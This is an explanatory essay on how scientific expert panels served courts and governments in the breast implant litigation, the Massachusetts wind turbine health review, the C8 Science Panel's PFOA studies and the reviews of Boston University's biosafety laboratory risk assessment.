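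The women's lawyers asked for a national panel. Judges in Oregon and New York had begun recruiting their own scientific advisers, and the lawyers feared that these judges would throw out their expert witnesses before any jury heard them. The manufacturers opposed the idea, although one of them had suggested it two years earlier. In August and September 1996, Pointer appointed four scientists, none of whom had done research on implants: Betty Diamond (immunology), Barbara Hulka (epidemiology), Nancy Kerkvliet (toxicology) and Peter Tugwell (rheumatology, the study of joint and connective tissue disease).

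Pointer asked the experts how far existing research gave a "reliable and reasonable scientific basis" for concluding that implants cause or worsen connective tissue disease or immune problems. They were not to examine patients or run new studies, and their task excluded local complications such as disfigurement. The two sides sent them more than 35 linear feet of documents. At Pointer's urging, each side then picked 40 priority articles for each expert, and the parties drew up an overall top 100. The experts also searched the literature themselves and rarely found anything the parties did not also send.

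They reported in November 1998, each writing a chapter:

- Kerkvliet found that most of the animal data indicated no change in how often autoimmune disease occurs or how severe it is.
- Diamond thought many of the immunological studies were badly designed, but concluded that women with implants did not show a silicone-induced abnormality in their immune cells.
- Hulka found no association with any connective tissue disease, or with all the definite ones combined.
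- Tugwell noted that many of the women's complaints are common in the general population, and found no features distinctive of silicone.

They jointly concluded that there was no reasonable and reliable scientific basis for blaming the implants. Hulka's chapter is stronger than this wording suggests, because it rests on studies that looked for the diseases. The wording alone could also describe a field in which no one had done such studies.

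Pointer had told the members to use the standard of proof of their own fields. One of the women's lawyers objected that this was the wrong standard, because scientists demand more certainty than civil law does. The lawyer had a point, since the members' testimony was meant for trials in which jurors would decide what was more likely than not. The choice of standard probably made little difference in this case, because four lines of evidence supported the same conclusion and later independent panels reached consistent conclusions. If Hulka had found a weak and uncertain association, the standard could have determined the finding.

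Some women said they had an "atypical" disease that fitted no existing diagnosis, which was harder to assess. In a later implant case that Green and colleagues cite, a court reasoned that researchers cannot use epidemiology to test for a disease if experts cannot specify how to diagnose it. A woman may still be ill in a way that medicine has not described, but a panel that reviews published studies is unlikely to discover such an illness.

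Pointer also asked whether other qualified people could disagree with the panel and still hold opinions that their colleagues would regard as legitimate and responsible. A judge needs to know this because four specialists might all be on the same side of a divided field. Some of the manufacturers' lawyers thought the question was unclear and said it required members to criticise other scientists in a way they normally would not. The panel had only one expert from each discipline, so there was little internal check on each chapter. One member wished that Pointer had appointed two from each.

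In Oregon, Judge Robert Jones made disagreement more visible by having four advisers write separately, without exchanging drafts. Three found little scientific support for the women's experts, while the fourth, an epidemiologist, thought the women's epidemiologists had generally used accepted reasoning. Jones excluded the testimony anyway in December 1996, partly because none of the 16 epidemiological studies showed a relative risk high enough to prove causation under Oregon law. An official reading the four reports would have learned where the case against the women was weakest.

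Pointer's process took three years and cost almost $1 million, plus more than $1.1 million for the panel members' lawyers. Near the end, the women's lawyers challenged Tugwell's independence over undisclosed contacts with Bristol-Myers Squibb, one of the defendants. The company told the Los Angeles Times that the contacts concerned arthritis treatments and were unrelated to implants (*Breast Implant Panel Accused of Conflict*). Pointer refused to disqualify Tugwell, finding the work unbiased and the instructions on such contacts ambiguous. Pointer said the report lowered settlement values because claims of disease throughout the body were no longer part of the negotiations.

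### The Massachusetts wind turbine panel

Massachusetts's environmental and public health departments convened a panel because people living near wind turbines were complaining of poor sleep and other symptoms. The state wanted to expand its wind power from 40 megawatts to 2,000 by 2020, so the convener had an interest in what the panel found. The panel's seven members came from universities and included a sleep neurologist, an epidemiologist, environmental health specialists, a former state health officer from Maine and two mechanical engineers, one of whom ran a wind energy centre. The departments asked them to review existing evidence and report within three months. They met three times and agreed on a single text, which the state published in January 2012.

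Ellenbogen and colleagues found only four studies of health near turbines that had led to peer-reviewed papers, two from Sweden and one each from the Netherlands and New Zealand. They also considered four reports that had not been peer-reviewed. Nearly all relied on questionnaires that people filled in after the turbines were running, so nobody could tell how the same people had felt before.

In the first Swedish study, 44% of people exposed to more than 40 A-weighted decibels of turbine noise (a measure adjusted for the sensitivity of the human ear) were more than slightly annoyed, while nobody exposed to less than 32.5 was. People in the noisiest places were more likely to return the questionnaire, which may have inflated the 44%. In the Dutch study, only 3% of the people who earned money from the turbines were annoyed, although they noticed the noise as much as others did. Perhaps the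 income changed their attitude, or perhaps it helped that some of them could switch the turbines off. People who could see a turbine were also more likely to be annoyed, and the studies could not properly separate the effect of seeing it from that of hearing it. The panel concluded that there was "limited" evidence that living near turbines is associated with annoyance.

There was less evidence on sleep. In New Zealand, 39 people living within two kilometres of a turbine reported worse sleep than 158 people living at least eight kilometres away, but only about a third of those approached had taken part. Two of the unreviewed reports also linked turbines to poor sleep. The panel also called this evidence limited, and said that noise from some turbines may disrupt sleep. It added that no study had examined the question adequately, because none had measured noise near sleepers while recording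 their sleep.

The panel gave little weight to a 2009 book that had popularised the term "wind turbine syndrome". Its author had interviewed 38 people from 10 families, choosing only families that lived near a turbine and had at least one member with severe symptoms. Choosing people this way guarantees that turbines and symptoms appear together, whether or not one causes the other. The panel found no evidence for such a syndrome.

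It nevertheless recommended that the state include night-time noise limits in its policy for new turbines. The limits it suggested came from Denmark and Germany:

| Land use | Suggested night limit, dB(A) |
|---|---|
| Residential | 37 in a wind of 6 metres per second, 39 at 8 |
| Sparsely populated | 42 at 6 metres per second, 44 at 8 |
| Villages and mixed use | 45 |
| Commercial | 50 |
| Industrial | 70 |

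The panel's members admitted that no research had established the noise level at which turbines disturb sleep. They gave their noise limits the lowest of their three grades, "promising practices", though the limits had some support from use in the field. So they were willing to recommend precautions even though the evidence was too weak to prove harm.

Other people's summaries of the report left out much of this. *Expert Panel*, in the trade magazine North American Windpower, said in its headline that turbines are not harmful to human health. *Wind Turbine Health Impact Study*, a web page by the campaign group VPIRG, said the panel had found no health impacts attributable to turbines. Both presented a mixture of "limited" and "insufficient" evidence as evidence of no harm.

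CommonWealth Beacon reported in *Wind turbines pose no health issue* that opponents of the turbines called the study a "whitewash" that relied on a selective reading of the literature and ignored residents' accounts. Eleanor Tillinghast of Windwise, a statewide group, said the outcome had been predetermined, and the group wanted a "truly independent" team to do more rigorous work. The claim that the outcome was predetermined is hard to reconcile with the findings on sleep and the proposed noise limits. The panel also reviewed public comments but treated individual accounts as the weakest kind of evidence, which is defensible because so many people sleep badly for other reasons. The complaint about rigour is stronger, because the panel itself said nobody had properly studied the problem residents were reporting, and the state gave it three months and did not ask it to collect data.

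Some of the best-known complaints came from Falmouth, on Cape Cod, where the town ran two turbines. In 2017 a state judge upheld a local board's ruling that the turbines were a nuisance to a neighbouring family, and ordered the town to shut them down. The town did not appeal and later dismantled them. A nuisance case depends on whether someone has unreasonably interfered with a neighbour's use of their home, so the family could win without proving that turbines cause disease.

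## A panel that produced its own evidence: PFOA in the Ohio Valley

The Massachusetts panel had only a few weak studies to review, and the state did not ask it to collect data. The C8 Science Panel also started with little evidence, but it had the money and time to produce more. Between 2005 and 2012 its three members ran 11 studies of people whose drinking water contained PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid), an industrial chemical also called C8 because its molecule has eight carbon atoms.

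DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and released it into the air and the Ohio River. The chemical seeped into the groundwater and reached six public water districts, two in West Virginia and four across the river in Ohio. *The C8 Health Project* (Frisbee, Brooks and colleagues, 2009) traces the dispute to a family who sold farmland to DuPont in 1984. DuPont turned the land into a waste site, which the family blamed for illness in the household and the deaths of almost 300 cattle. The family settled confidentially in 2001. That August, other residents sued DuPont over their drinking water. Their case became a class action for everyone who had drunk the contaminated water for at least a year.

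The residents asked for medical monitoring, meaning regular tests to catch diseases early. West Virginia's highest court had ruled in 1999 that people who were not yet ill could claim this if they showed, among other things, a "probable link" between the chemical and human disease. Most of the existing research concerned male factory workers, and its results were inconsistent. A jury could have ruled for either side, which probably made both sides more willing to let scientists decide.

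### The settlement

The two sides settled through mediation in September 2004, and the court approved the settlement the following February. DuPont would pay $70 million to benefit the class, install water filters and fund a panel of three epidemiologists. If the panel found a probable link between PFOA and any disease, DuPont would pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring, and class members with that disease could sue for compensation. Class members could not sue over a disease that the panel did not link to PFOA. Both sides therefore accepted the consequences of the panel's finding before anyone knew what it would be. The settlement also suspended the deadlines for suing until the panel finished.

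Lawyers for both sides interviewed candidates and jointly chose Tony Fletcher of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, Kyle Steenland of Emory University and David Savitz, now at Brown University. A separate firm, the Garden City Group, held the money and signed the members' contracts under the court's supervision. Every quarter the members had to tell both sides what they had spent and when they expected to finish.

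The three panelists had to decide, for each disease, whether it was "more likely than not that there is a link" with PFOA among class members. Agreement by two of them was enough.

### The survey

The settlement required the residents' side to spend at least $20 million of the $70 million on health and education projects. The parties later agreed to spend the whole sum on a health survey of the class, including payments to participants. The survey was run by Brookmar, a company created for the purpose, not by the Science Panel.

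Brookmar set up temporary offices in each water district. It paid each eligible person $150 for completing a questionnaire and another $250 for giving blood. In 13 months it enrolled 69,030 people, so these payments came to at most about $28 million. Participants included an estimated 80% of those then living in the six districts, an unusually high rate for a health survey. Frisbee and colleagues think both public concern and the money contributed.

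The typical participant had six to eight times as much PFOA in their blood as the average American. In Little Hocking, Ohio, the most contaminated district, the average was 228 nanograms per millilitre, compared with a national median of about 5. Brookmar also obtained medical records to check about 36,000 of the diagnoses people had reported.

A second laboratory tested some of the blood samples as a check. During the first four months, the main laboratory's readings were consistently about 30% higher, apparently because of a fault in its calibration samples. The main laboratory had to retest about 25,000 frozen samples. Without the check, later studies using the data would have contained the same error.

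### What the panel added

The panel's members reworked the lawyers' two-stage plan for their work, and by November 2006 they were proposing at least nine studies of their own. They used the survey, but it measured the PFOA in people's blood and their health at the same time, so it could not show which changed first. For example, a damaged liver may clear PFOA more slowly, so people with liver disease could have more PFOA in their blood even if it had done them no harm.

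A blood sample also shows little about exposure long ago. Once exposure ends, the amount of PFOA in the blood halves about every three and a half years. Someone who had left the valley 20 years before the survey would have only about 2% of the extra PFOA from living there left in their blood.

The members therefore reconstructed each person's exposure. They estimated how much PFOA had reached each water supply from the plant's yearly releases, wind patterns, river flow and groundwater movement. They combined this with where people had lived and how much water they drank to estimate how the PFOA level in each person's blood had changed over time. Steenland, Fletcher and colleagues report in *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (2020) that the model's predictions for 2005–2006 had a correlation of 0.69 with the levels measured in the survey, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is good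 enough to separate heavily exposed groups from lightly exposed ones, though the estimate for any one person could be well off. Illness could not distort the estimates, because they were based on water contamination rather than blood measurements.

The panel then had to find out who had become ill, and when. About 74% of the adults in the survey agreed to take part in further research, and the panel interviewed 82% of those, or roughly 32,700 people, according to *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population*. It recruited a second group from the plant's current and former workers. The researchers checked the diseases people reported against medical records and disease registries, according to *Design, Methods, and Population for a Study of PFOA Health Effects* (Winquist, Lally and colleagues, 2013).

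The cholesterol findings show why the extra studies were useful. Many surveys had found that people with more PFOA in their blood had higher cholesterol, but that could have been because the body handles the two substances in similar ways. The panel measured both in 560 adults, then again after PFOA levels had fallen. Cholesterol had dropped more in the people whose PFOA had dropped more. The modelled exposures also predicted who would be diagnosed with high cholesterol. Steenland and colleagues write that major doubts would have remained with only one-off surveys.

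Because everyone in the class had been exposed, most of the panel's studies compared people who had drunk a lot of PFOA with people who had drunk less. Even the least exposed group usually had more PFOA in their blood than other Americans. If a small dose caused most of the harm, these comparisons could miss it.

The members also sent their studies to scientific journals, where outside reviewers could look for mistakes. But the main thyroid study was not published until 2014, two years after the finding that relied on it.

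### Pressure on the members

The lawsuit divided the area around Parkersburg, where many families depended on the plant. *Class Action Settlement Documents*, by the residents' lawyers at Hill, Peterson, Carper, Bee & Deitzler, recounts that Joe Kiger, a lead plaintiff who wanted to know whether the water was safe, took a lot of abuse, as did the other plaintiffs. Residents also worried that taking part in the survey could affect their insurance or their jobs.

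DuPont resisted the panel's plan to study its workers, who had often had the highest exposures. It said the study fell outside the settlement and that its own research had found death rates no higher than at its other plants. That research had also found slightly more kidney disease, diabetes and heart disease, which the company attributed to chance. Judge Arthur Gustke responded, "It will be my ruling that they get it" (Claims Journal, 2006). The panel eventually studied 3,713 workers.

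DuPont had already set up its own review board, on which outside epidemiologists advised the company. Board members complained in private emails that DuPont had misrepresented the evidence on PFOA when it announced the results of a worker study, according to The Pump Handle, a public health blog drawing on reporting in the Charleston Gazette. The members may have been as independent-minded as the Science Panel, but their board did not have a court's backing.

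The residents' side pressured the panel too. In January 2010 Fletcher asked the parties how the panel should interpret "probable link". Bilott (2010), a lawyer for the residents, replied by letter that the members were acting as a "surrogate jury" rather than doing ordinary academic research. He said they should find a link if the evidence leaned that way "even in the slightest degree".

Bilott was right that the settlement used the civil standard of more likely than not, and it was reasonable to remind scientists who were used to demanding more. But the letter also described a probable link as something less than causation, which concerns what the panel had to establish, not how sure it had to be. A panel can be 51% sure that two things occur together or 51% sure that one contributes to the other, and the second claim is much harder to support. The members seem to have chosen the second,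 since looking back in 2020 they said a probable link meant that exposure had more probably than not *contributed* to disease.

The longest-running complaint was that the panel took too long. In 2006 it expected to finish in 2011 and spend $10 million to $15 million. *"Why not sooner?" asks Judge Beane* (Lyons 2011) reported that at a hearing in May 2011, J. D. Beane, the judge in charge of the case, expressed frustration at how long the panel was taking. The panel had not received the survey data until April 2008, almost two years after the survey ended, and it was still interviewing people in 2011. It announced its first findings that December and its last in October 2012, having spent about $35 million. By then, residents had waited 11 years since the lawsuit began. A panel that relied on the survey alone could have answered them much sooner, but they would have had far less reason to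 believe the answer.

The members have argued that joint oversight by two opponents protected them. Neither DuPont nor the residents' lawyers could change the panel's instructions alone, and each side had good reason to expose any favour the other sought. When they disagreed, as they did over the workers, the judge decided. The company advised by the Sakhalin whale panel had a stronger position because it negotiated the terms of reference with IUCN, without an opposing party. Joint oversight does less for people outside the lawsuit, since both sides may be content to keep information private. The panel said in 2006 that it would prefer to publish its quarterly reports. In June 2007, Judge Beane ruled that it should release more information, according to Hur Herald's *Judge Says Public Should Know More About DuPont's C-8 Problem* (2007).

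### Six probable links

The panel judged 55 diseases and found a probable link with six:

- high cholesterol
- ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory disease of the bowel
- thyroid disease
- kidney cancer
- testicular cancer
- pregnancy-induced hypertension, which is high blood pressure brought on by pregnancy, including pre-eclampsia

It found no probable link with the rest, which included heart disease, birth defects, miscarriage, liver disease and every other cancer it considered.

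If chance alone produces an apparent link one time in 20, a harmless chemical tested against 55 diseases will seem to cause about three of them. The C8 Science Panel acknowledged this problem in its reports but said it still had to judge each disease individually. It considered how strong an association was, whether different studies agreed, whether more exposure meant more disease, and whether animal research made the effect plausible. It gave its own studies more weight than other people's. The evidence on ulcerative colitis was among the strongest, because the risk rose with exposure both in people's past records and in cases that appeared after the survey.

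The panel's charge under the settlement was to assess links to disease, and this also shaped the list. The panel concluded that PFOA raises the level of a liver enzyme, a sign of damage to liver cells. But its studies found no increase in diagnosed liver disease, so the enzyme finding led to no remedy.

### The Medical Panel and the monitoring programme

Because the panel found probable links, DuPont had to keep paying for the water filters. Taft, Bilott's law firm, says this obligation is permanent. The findings also started the medical monitoring, and the two sides jointly chose three doctors, Dean Baker, Melissa McDiarmid and Harold Sox, to decide which tests people should have.

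Doctors normally recommend screening healthy people only if finding a disease early improves their prospects enough to justify the cost and the false alarms. But C-8 Medical Panel (2013) explains that, under the settlement, the panel's doctors did not have to show that early treatment helped, could largely ignore cost, and could recommend a test because people wanted reassurance. They offered screening to the whole class, however little contaminated water someone had drunk. Since most of the Science Panel's studies had no unexposed comparison group, nobody could identify class members who were at no extra risk.

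Very few people used the programme. It sent out 98,956 notices, and by 2015, the year of the first trial, 6,111 people had registered and nearly 4,800 of them had qualified. WV Press reported that they had made 620 appointments with doctors and that the programme had approved $23,840 in payments. That is about 0.01 per cent of the $235 million.

Harry Deitzler, a lawyer for the residents, suspected that the "onerous" paperwork was the main problem. In an open letter published by West Virginia Public Broadcasting, Paul Brooks, a retired physician, blamed legalistic notices and town meetings held when people were at work. He also wrote that some participants had received bills for tests that should have been free, and that the administrator had earned nearly $10 million while paying out less than 1% of the fund. Brooks had co-owned Brookmar and belonged to a group campaigning against DuPont,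 so he was not neutral. But the turnout for the survey lends weight to his criticism. Some 69,000 people had given Brookmar their time and, in nearly every case, their blood when it paid them $400 and opened offices nearby.

The settlement's terms probably also kept spending down. The fund did not cover treatment or any test that a doctor would have ordered for an unexposed patient. For pregnancy-induced hypertension, for instance, it would pay only for a home blood pressure monitor, because doctors already check the blood pressure of every pregnant woman.

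Brooks addressed the letter to the three doctors and asked them to take charge, but they had no power to do so. Baker (2021), in *C8 (PFOA) Medical Monitoring Program as Component of a Class Action Settlement*, states that the Medical Panel had no part in running, overseeing or evaluating the programme. The settlement included careful protections for the experts' independence but apparently did much less to ensure that anyone would use their recommendations.

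### The lawsuits

The findings had far more effect in court. DuPont could no longer deny that PFOA can cause the six diseases. It could still argue that something else had caused a particular person's illness, and relative risks measured in a population are hard to apply to one patient. The first three juries still found for the plaintiffs and awarded them more than $18 million in total, according to Louisville Public Media's *DuPont Offers $670M Settlement For 'Teflon' Chemical Contamination Of Water* (2017).

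In February 2017 DuPont and its spin-off Chemours agreed to pay $670.7 million to settle about 3,550 lawsuits, an average of about $189,000 per lawsuit before any lawyers' fees. The two companies split the cost equally, and DuPont (2017) stated that both denied any wrongdoing. In 2021 DuPont, Chemours and Corteva agreed to pay another $83 million to settle about 95 remaining cases and some not yet filed.

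No one can know what the residents would have won without the panel. They would have had to prove to each jury that PFOA can cause the disease in question, with much less research to rely on. The panel also saved DuPont from lawsuits by class members over the other 49 diseases.

### Later evidence

A panel that reports whatever it judges more likely than not should expect to be wrong fairly often. If the members were 70% sure of each of the six links, about two would probably be wrong.

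The panel's three members and five colleagues reviewed the research again in 2020, and were fairly critical of it even though it was mostly their own. They thought the link with cholesterol had held up well, but found no sign that PFOA leads to heart disease. They also still believed in the link with ulcerative colitis, although a Swedish study had found no increase in the disease among 60,000 people with contaminated water. The main pollutants in that water were related chemicals rather than PFOA. People in the Swedish town had a median of 15 nanograms of PFOA per millilitre of blood, compared with an average of about 80 in the Ohio Valley.

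They had become less confident in the thyroid link because other studies were few and inconsistent. They found only two new studies on pregnancy-induced hypertension, and only one supported the link.

They called the evidence on both cancers "suggestive". The evidence on kidney cancer had grown somewhat stronger, mainly because of a study by the US National Cancer Institute. It compared 324 patients with 324 similar people without the disease, and found that the risk rose with PFOA even at the levels common in the general population. A study of workers at another chemical company, 3M, had found no excess of the disease, but with only 16 exposed cases it had little power to detect one. For testicular cancer, almost all the evidence still came from the panel's own studies, since the disease is rare and few other populations have had so much exposure.

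In November 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) moved PFOA from "possibly carcinogenic" to its top group, "carcinogenic to humans". This only partly vindicates the panel. IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025) explains that the decision rested on tumours in rats and on biological changes in exposed people, such as weaker immune responses. IARC found "limited" evidence from studies of human cancer, and only for the kidney and testis. It also noted that three of the studies linking PFOA to kidney cancer had some participants in common, so they are not three separate confirmations.

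In 2022, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published a review of PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA. The review found evidence of an association with high cholesterol and kidney cancer, according to the academies' announcement, *New Report Calls for Expanded PFAS Testing* (Lowry, 2022). The evidence for the panel's other four diseases was more limited, according to *PFAS testing needed for those with high exposure* (Widener, 2022).

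| Probable link in 2012 | Members and colleagues, 2020 | National Academies, 2022 (all PFAS) |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | Consistent evidence | Stronger group |
| Kidney cancer | Suggestive, slightly stronger than before | Stronger group |
| Ulcerative colitis | Still supported, few studies | More limited |
| Testicular cancer | Suggestive, few studies | More limited |
| Pregnancy-induced hypertension | Mixed, few studies | More limited |
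| Thyroid disease | Weaker than before | More limited |

Nobody has refuted any of the panel's six probable links. The evidence is strongest for high cholesterol and weakest for thyroid disease. Several of the others remain uncertain mainly because hardly anyone has repeated the work in a population with comparable exposure.

The academies' stronger group also included a weaker antibody response and reduced growth in fetuses and infants, neither of which the panel had linked to PFOA. In 2012 the panel thought there was too little evidence on immune function and found no probable link with common infections. By 2020 its members accepted that many studies consistently showed PFOA impairing the immune system, though they still saw no clear increase in infectious disease.

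They were not persuaded that PFOA lowers birth weight. A pregnant woman's blood volume tends to expand more when her baby is larger, which dilutes the PFOA in her blood. Mothers of smaller babies may therefore have higher readings even if PFOA has no effect on growth. The link was weaker in studies that took blood early in pregnancy, as would be expected if dilution explained it, and adding the Ohio Valley data reduced the pooled effect to about zero.

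None of this changed the remedy. When the Medical Panel updated its protocols in 2021, the programme still offered thyroid tests and covered only the six diseases from 2012.

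## Panels that check someone else's risk assessment

Some panels review an existing risk assessment, whereas the C8 Science Panel had to produce its own. A company or agency that wants to run a hazardous plant or laboratory writes a long document arguing that the facility is safe, and the panel tests that argument. Outside reviewers of an AI developer's risk report or safety case have the same task.

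Checking a risk assessment is quicker than doing eight years of original research, but its authors have already chosen what the reviewers will look at. An assessment can be accurate on every page and still mislead because of what it omits. Reviewers therefore ask which accidents the authors considered and whether a worse one is missing. They check whether the models and data support the stated probabilities, and whether the authors compared the plan with realistic alternatives, such as another location. If some of the evidence is secret, they also need to know whether it could change the conclusion.

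The choice of which accidents to assess matters especially when the harm would be rare and severe and has not yet happened. A planned laboratory in Boston had no past harm to measure, so the dispute over it was largely about which disasters its planners had to consider.

### The Boston laboratory

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government funded new laboratories to study dangerous pathogens. In September 2003 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded Boston University's medical centre $128 million to build one in the South End, next to Roxbury, in a crowded part of the city with many poor and minority residents. The building would include laboratories at biosafety level 3 and at level 4, the strictest, which is for deadly agents such as Ebola that had no treatment. The level 4 space would take up only 13% of the building but caused nearly all the local concern, according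 to the National Research Council's *Continuing Assistance to the National Institutes of Health* (2011).

State law required the developer, a partnership that included the university's trustees, to report on the project's environmental effects. *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (Spina, 2007), a ruling by the state's highest court, recounts that the draft report covered wind, shadows and parking but not the research, and that the state's environment secretary then asked for a "worst case". The developer's consultants imagined someone dropping a container of dry anthrax while every containment system failed. They estimated that ten billion spores would escape, but that only 400,000 would be airborne and small enough to inhale. The most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 of a spore, which in practice means none.

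That calculation may well have been right, but anthrax does not spread from person to person, so it could not show what would happen if a worker caught a contagious disease and took it home. The developer also ignored a local group's repeated request to consider less crowded locations. The secretary approved the report anyway on 15 November 2004. Three months later the developer disclosed that three researchers in one of the medical centre's level 2 laboratories had caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, and that the state laboratory had confirmed this three days before the approval. The secretary found no evidence of concealment. Tularemia does not spread between people either, but the neighbours could now cite a real accident.

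Residents sued in state court in 2005 and in federal court in 2006. In August 2006 a state judge, Ralph Gants, threw out the secretary's approval, and the developer and the university appealed. They argued that the law covered only likely damage, and that a release of pathogens was unlikely. The high court rejected that argument in December 2007. Spina wrote that the law covers damage that a release would be likely to cause, even if the chance of a release is remote. Otherwise, a developer could avoid describing a catastrophe by estimating that it was improbable, and outsiders would have little to check.

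One justice, Robert Cordy, agreed with the result but warned against reading the decision too broadly. Hospitals and prisons can also spread disease, and Cordy did not think the law obliged all of them to study worst cases. But in Boston the secretary had asked for such a study and then accepted an inadequate one.

At the court's hearing, the chief justice had described the case as a "not in my backyard" dispute. Klare Allen, the resident whose name is on the lawsuits, called this "very insulting", according to *Judge's remarks irk BU biolab opponents*, a news report on Boston University's website. The Scientist's *Another bump for Boston biolab* (2007) reported that the rulings did not halt construction and that the building was already 70% complete.

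### Two panels review the government's assessment

NIH had meanwhile written its own new assessment comparing Boston with a suburban site in Tyngsborough, Massachusetts, and a rural one in Peterborough, New Hampshire. In the July 2007 draft, NIH concluded that Boston was the safest of the three, according to *NIH botched biolab safety study* (Grens, 2007).

The state asked the National Research Council (2007), the working arm of the US national academies, to review the draft. In November, its committee of 11 experts found the draft "not sound and credible". *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al* (Saris, 2013), a later federal ruling, quotes the committee's main criticisms. NIH had not properly developed worst cases and had not provided the information needed to compare the sites. For example, it assumed that staff would drive to work at all three sites and would be unlikely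 to use trains or buses, even in the middle of Boston. This removed one of the main reasons an infection might spread faster in a city.

The committee also pointed out that level 4 pathogens are not necessarily the most dangerous to the public. They are classified as level 4 because they are deadly and untreatable, not because they spread easily. Some level 3 agents could threaten a city more, so a review that concentrated on Ebola because residents feared it most could have missed the larger risk.

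In March 2008 NIH set up a Blue Ribbon Panel of 16 specialists in fields such as infectious disease, risk assessment and bioethics, and asked the National Research Council's committee to return and review the risk assessment at several stages. The Blue Ribbon Panel, whose role differed from the committee's, advised NIH on which pathogens, accidents and methods to study, and later judged the result. One of its members, Stephen Eubank, helped shape the model of how people meet and infect each other. Another, Jean Patterson, was one of six experts who supplied estimates where published data were missing.

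The National Research Council's committee was less involved in the work, although Charles Haas, another of those six experts, was an outside reviewer of its final letter. The Blue Ribbon Panel was partly reviewing its own advice, and it answered to the agency that had funded the laboratory and written the rejected draft, so the committee was probably in a better position to refuse approval. In 2010 it declined to endorse the NIH contractors' sample analyses as scientifically and technically sound.

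### The assessment of 2012

NIH published the finished assessment in July 2012, after four years of work by its contractors. It runs to more than 2,700 pages, and NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment* (2012) includes a guide for ordinary readers. The contractors chose 13 pathogens, seven from level 3 and six from level 4, and listed about 300 things that could go wrong. They grouped similar events and analysed a few severe examples in detail:

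- a worker pricks a finger with a contaminated needle
- a tube breaks in a centrifuge, a machine that spins samples at high speed, and releases pathogens into the air
- an earthquake destroys the building
- an aircraft or vehicle crashes
- somebody steals or releases a pathogen deliberately

For each accident, the contractors estimated how often it would happen and how much of the pathogen people would receive. They then estimated the chance that this dose would infect someone, using animal experiments or expert opinion because testing this on people would be unethical. Finally, they asked whether that person would infect others. Only plague, SARS, Ebola and the 1918 influenza virus had enough data for a mathematical model of this last step.

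They made some deliberately pessimistic assumptions. In the needle scenario, for instance, the worker always becomes infected and neither notices nor reports the injury. These are some of the results given by NIH and Saris:

| Event | Estimated frequency |
|---|---|
| A centrifuge leak goes unnoticed | Once in 1 to 100 years |
| An unnoticed needle injury infects a worker | Once in 100 to 10,000 years |
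| 1918 influenza spreads from a worker to the public | Once in 550 to 16,000 years |
| 1918 influenza infects more than 1,000 people | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years |
| An earthquake destroys the building and releases its pathogens | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years |
| Such an earthquake infects a member of the public with Rift Valley fever | About once in 100,000 years |
| Such an earthquake infects a member of the public with Ebola | About once in 6 million years |

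An earthquake seems less dangerous than most people would expect because the laboratory would hold only small quantities of each pathogen, and the open air would dilute them. A single infected worker who felt well enough to go home would be a greater danger to the city, which the 2004 anthrax scenario could not have shown.

NIH said that infections from the influenza or SARS viruses might occur over 500 to 5,000 years of operation, "far beyond the facility lifetime of 50 years". This is misleading, because such an infection could happen in the first year. If influenza spreads to the public once in 550 years on average, the chance that it does so at least once in 50 years is about 9%. If it spreads once in 16,000 years, the chance is about 0.3%. The pessimistic assumptions probably make these figures too high, and most such infections would not start a large outbreak. Still, a neighbour might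 react differently to "up to 9%" than to "far beyond the facility lifetime".

The contractors could not rely on the safety record of existing laboratories alone because, although reassuring, it is too short to establish that infections are as rare as the assessment says. The best available survey found no infections in 700,000 hours of work at level 4, equivalent to about 350 people working full-time for a year. Even if the true rate were one infection for every 117 years of full-time work, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in a record of that length. At that rate, a laboratory with ten people working full-time at level 4 would have an infection about every 12 years.

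### What the reviews changed

The reviews and lawsuits together forced NIH to study contagious diseases and compare locations seriously. In 2007 NIH had called Boston the safest of the three sites, but the resulting 2012 assessment found the risk to the public slightly higher there than at the other two. NIH considered the difference too small to matter, and in January 2013 it reaffirmed its decision to fund the laboratory in Boston.

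The Blue Ribbon Panel praised the work more highly than the National Research Council did, calling it the most scientifically sound study possible at that point. The Council had last reviewed a 1,700-page draft in late 2011. In its letter, it called the draft a "substantial improvement" and said the work was now "closer to reaching its goal" of being scientifically and technically sound. It wanted NIH to separate expert opinion from published data more clearly, and to explain why it had not modelled a worker carrying a contaminated object out of the building. It also thought the contractors had underestimated how often equipment would fail and staff would break the rules. But it said NIH needed no further advice from it.

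In September 2013 federal judge Patti Saris ruled for NIH, writing that both groups of experts had scrutinised and approved the method. This is a generous reading of the National Research Council's letters, though its committee did call the modelling of how infections spread "satisfactory".

The federal environmental law at issue also required less than the residents wanted. An agency must take a "hard look" at a project's consequences, but may go ahead even if the project is unwise. Saris thought it might have been wiser to build the laboratory somewhere less crowded, and that NIH should ideally have done this work before funding any research there. But the judge could decide only whether NIH had considered the risks properly, and on scientific questions had to defer to an agency backed by two panels. Under that law, the reviews could improve NIH's reasoning but not force it to choose another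 site.

### What the residents still disputed

The comparison of the three sites depended on how many people an infected worker would meet. The contractors simulated the population of each site's postal district on a spring weekday and counted contacts of at least ten minutes. The average person had 44 in Boston, about 38 at the suburban site and 21 at the rural one. The residents objected that the count left out brief contacts on crowded trains and pavements. NIH replied that scientists had no accepted way to model such contacts, and that its figures for influenza and SARS came partly from outbreaks in cities with public transport, such as Singapore and Toronto.

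Saris found the residents' point troubling but accepted the omission, because both panels had advised against modelling anything the scientific literature could not support. The judge added that any extra risk would come mainly from level 3 pathogens, which 11 other laboratories in the Boston area could already handle. NIH's answer supports its estimate for Boston better than it supports its comparison of the sites. Data from Singapore can show roughly how fast a disease spreads in a big city, but not how much faster it would spread there than in a small New Hampshire town. Leaving out brief contacts may well have made the sites look more alike than they are.

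The residents also wanted a total risk for all 300 events, but nobody ever gave them one. NIH refused, arguing that a sum of the few it had analysed would mislead people. That is true, but analysing the worst event in each group gives an upper limit only on severity, not on how often something goes wrong. If ten different accidents each happen once in 1,000 years, one of them will happen about once in 100 years.

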